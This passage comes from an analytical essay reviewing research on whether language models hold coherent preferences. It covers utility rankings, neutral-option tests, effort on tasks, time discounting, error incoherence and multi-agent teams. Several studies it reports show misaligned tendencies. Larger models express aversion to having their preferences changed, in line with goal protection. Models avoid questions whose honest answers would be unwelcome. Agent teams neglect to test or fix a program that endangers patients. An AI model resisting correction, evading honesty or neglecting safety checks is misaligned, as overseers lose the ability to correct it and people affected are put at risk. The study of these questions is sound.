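These results are evidence of unity of choice, at least when models choose between two sentences. But when Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option highest in their fitted utility ranking only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

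### When "no preference" is an option

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report that it is indifferent or has no ranking. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this affected the earlier finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In March 2025 they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

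Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and they think its choices reveal the preference anyway. But GPT-4o may have no preference and fall back on some slight association when it has to answer, as a shopper might always take the tin on the left.

A tie-breaker could produce a rate as large as ten to one. The rate comes from curves fitted to choices between different numbers of lives, and if a model's choices depend little on those numbers, a slight leaning towards one country will produce a large ratio. A better test would keep the neutral answer and vary the numbers. If GPT-4o still chose to save one Japanese person over five Americans, it would be doing more than breaking ties.

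The neutral answer could mean that two options are exactly equal to the model, or that it doesn't rank them at all, as Nadia doesn't rank the post against staying at home. Average confidence can't distinguish these cases either, since both can produce an even split of answers. So the evidence for completeness is weaker than the evidence for transitivity.

The form of a question can also change the answer. Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 survey questions, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. The resulting shifts were often larger than a standard deviation of the differences between countries in human surveys. Mazeika and colleagues reduce the effect of order by averaging over both orders. But if a model always answers "A", averaging makes it look undecided between the outcomes, when it may not be comparing them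 at all.

### Choices with consequences

A model can say that it would like a kayak without having to act on that preference. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles that models state with their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object in *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026) that those choices were still hypothetical. In their experiments, 20 models had to start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, the models were given pairs of questions like those people post on Quora and had to answer the one they picked from each pair.

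More capable models made fewer circular choices between these questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the measure of cycles. But some models strongly favoured whatever appeared in one of the two positions. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, which used professional tasks, the correlation without the biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

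Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the biased models in, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That seems right if the question is whether a model's choices fit one ranking. But part of the trend may come from the more capable models no longer favouring one position, so it doesn't show that they have acquired firmer values.

The models did share some clear preferences. They were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Developers have no obvious reason to train for either preference, so these may be more cases of goals that differ from the training reward.

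If a model's utilities worked like a person's desires, it should also try harder for what it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was near the top of its ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other.

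Blinded judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, a result that chance could explain. The models had room to improve, since urging them to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time. Their work was also worse when the sponsor's money would go to something plainly harmful than when the prompt named no cause.

A person who wanted one outcome much more than another would normally work harder for it, but these models did not. A model might have preferences and still behave this way because it doesn't believe in the sponsor, or because it thinks it should do good work regardless of the prize. Still, although the models' rankings describe one kind of choice very well, they reveal little about how the models pursue a task.

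Under uncertainty, different combinations of goals and beliefs can lead to the same decision. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for their beliefs separately. They gave descriptions of patients to four model configurations, including two of GPT-5, and asked in one prompt how likely a disease was and in another whether to diagnose it. They then looked for the weights on missed cases and false alarms that best explained the decisions.

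Suppose these costs imply that missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the model can't defer the decision, it should diagnose the disease whenever it thinks the probability is above 10 per cent, the point at which the expected costs of the two errors are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). A model that puts the probability at 30 per cent and doesn't diagnose the disease has acted against its apparent objective. In May 2026, Yamin and colleagues found that models were substantially but imperfectly consistent, and that they were poor at describing the costs that explained their decisions.

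Models' judgements about other people's preferences are sometimes inconsistent too. If a model says that a customer would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also say that she would pay $7 to exchange the pen for the mug. In August 2026, Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested such judgements in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function summarises them faithfully. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI agent to act on a customer's behalf, but it doesn't show how consistent the model's own choices are.

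### Preferences about the future

Mazeika and colleagues also offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one badly. Among models whose answers were regular enough to analyse, the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues stress that such a curve gives considerable weight to the distant future.

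The same curve made Nadia plan to practise on Friday and then go out instead, so a model that followed it might also reverse its plans and lack unity over time. The experiment doesn't show models doing this, because one of the two sums was always available immediately. To look for reversals, a researcher would have to delay both sums, as Kirby and Herrnstein did with people.

In another test, models ranked futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences, as Omohundro's argument about goal protection would predict. But the models were only giving an opinion about change, and Mazeika and colleagues say that this does not show them actively resisting it. An aversion to change also cannot by itself keep a model's values in place. When the researchers retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the preferences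 of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

### Random and systematic errors

Another way to look for a goal is to see how a model fails. If it consistently pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January 2026, usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

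error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. The model's "error-incoherence" is its variance divided by its total error.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 14 equally often | 10 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
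| 12 and 16 equally often | 14 | 16 | 4 | 4/20 = 0.2 |

Hägele and colleagues adapted this measure to multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and software repairs that automatic tests could check. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer these models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent.

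Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the random share of those errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the randomness, but an agent can't do this with actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

In a separate experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Across progressively larger models, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models improved faster at identifying the target than at moving towards it consistently. Training on one objective did not make them pursue it coherently here.

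Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is limited, because scattered answers don't imply the absence of a goal. A student who wants only to pass an exam will guess at the hardest questions, and might guess differently on another day. Likewise, a consistent mistake may come from a false belief rather than a bad goal. The tasks they studied also had right answers, and Hägele and colleagues worry that bias, or consistent error, would come to dominate in capable models if the training objective were wrong.

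### Several agents on one task

Developers now often run several copies of a model as a team, so researchers can test whether a shared objective leads separate agents to act as one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compares single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

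No program could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the first target required treating at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient, more than the second target allowed. The agents had the same two targets, but nobody had told them how to trade one off against the other.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams of agents than for those written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model's capability did not predict how well its teams would match a single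 agent.

The lack of an instruction about trade-offs cannot explain the gap, because the single agent had no such instruction either. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it if they found that it endangered patients. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on the sepsis task, but this advantage shrank to 4 points after controlling for whether agents tested the program, discovered the danger and tried to fix it. Another model had labelled these behaviours knowing how each run ended, which may have biased its labels, and the explanation worked less well for the news task.

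Srinivasan and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention. They had the manager write a safety specification and gave one programmer authority to change any part of the program. This reliably made the sepsis teams' programs as safe as those of single agents again, whereas group chats and mutual review did not. The programmer's role resembles that of Garnett's foreign minister, whose office allows them to act for the country. But the study measured the programs' safety, which does not show that the team as a whole wrote them.

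In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen gave each agent a different user to serve, so their teams had no common objective. When agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for one agent serving all the users. One might expect this of agents with separate aims, and it is little evidence of how a common aim would affect them.

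Another of their experiments, in which four agents each had a software fix to deliver before a deadline but lacked time for all four, comes closer to that question. Opus 5 teams delivered 81 per cent of the best achievable value, and a single coordinator 92 per cent. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a team leader dropped the last fix, the teams reached 97 per cent. Opus 5 agents who knew the order did about as well without a leader.

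A shared ranking does not help an agent that acts before it has the relevant facts. Personal assistants placing a group order often did so before reading a message about what one of the users wanted. When Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed, the teams honoured that user's request 45.5 per cent of the time. Letting only a leader place the order barely changed this figure, but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1 per cent.

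Agents can also fail to act as one because they are too alike. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. They had identical instructions and the same evidence that A was working, but did not know the capacities or see one another's choices. When all nine chose A, they completed six jobs. A dispatcher who knew the capacities would have sent seven agents to A and two to B, and eight jobs would have been completed. The clerks with a shared price list never had this problem because their work did not require them to do different things.

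### The ranking inside the model

Among these studies, an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues comes closest to showing unity of authorship. They trained a linear formula to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the model's answers did. This gives some support to the mentalistic reading of utility, because it suggests that the ranking exists inside the model and not only in the researchers' summary of its choices.

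However, a model can contain information that doesn't control what it does. To show that the ranking causes the choices, researchers would have to alter the internal activity and see whether the choices changed to match. Even that would not establish authorship. Daniel's brain presumably contains a signal that ranks heroin above an evening with his daughter, and that signal may well cause him to go to his dealer.

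We can tell Daniel from his contented neighbour partly by asking them what they think of their choices. This is risky with current models, because the ones Yamin and colleagues tested could not accurately describe the priorities behind their own diagnoses. A model might endorse a decision without being able to identify what led to it.
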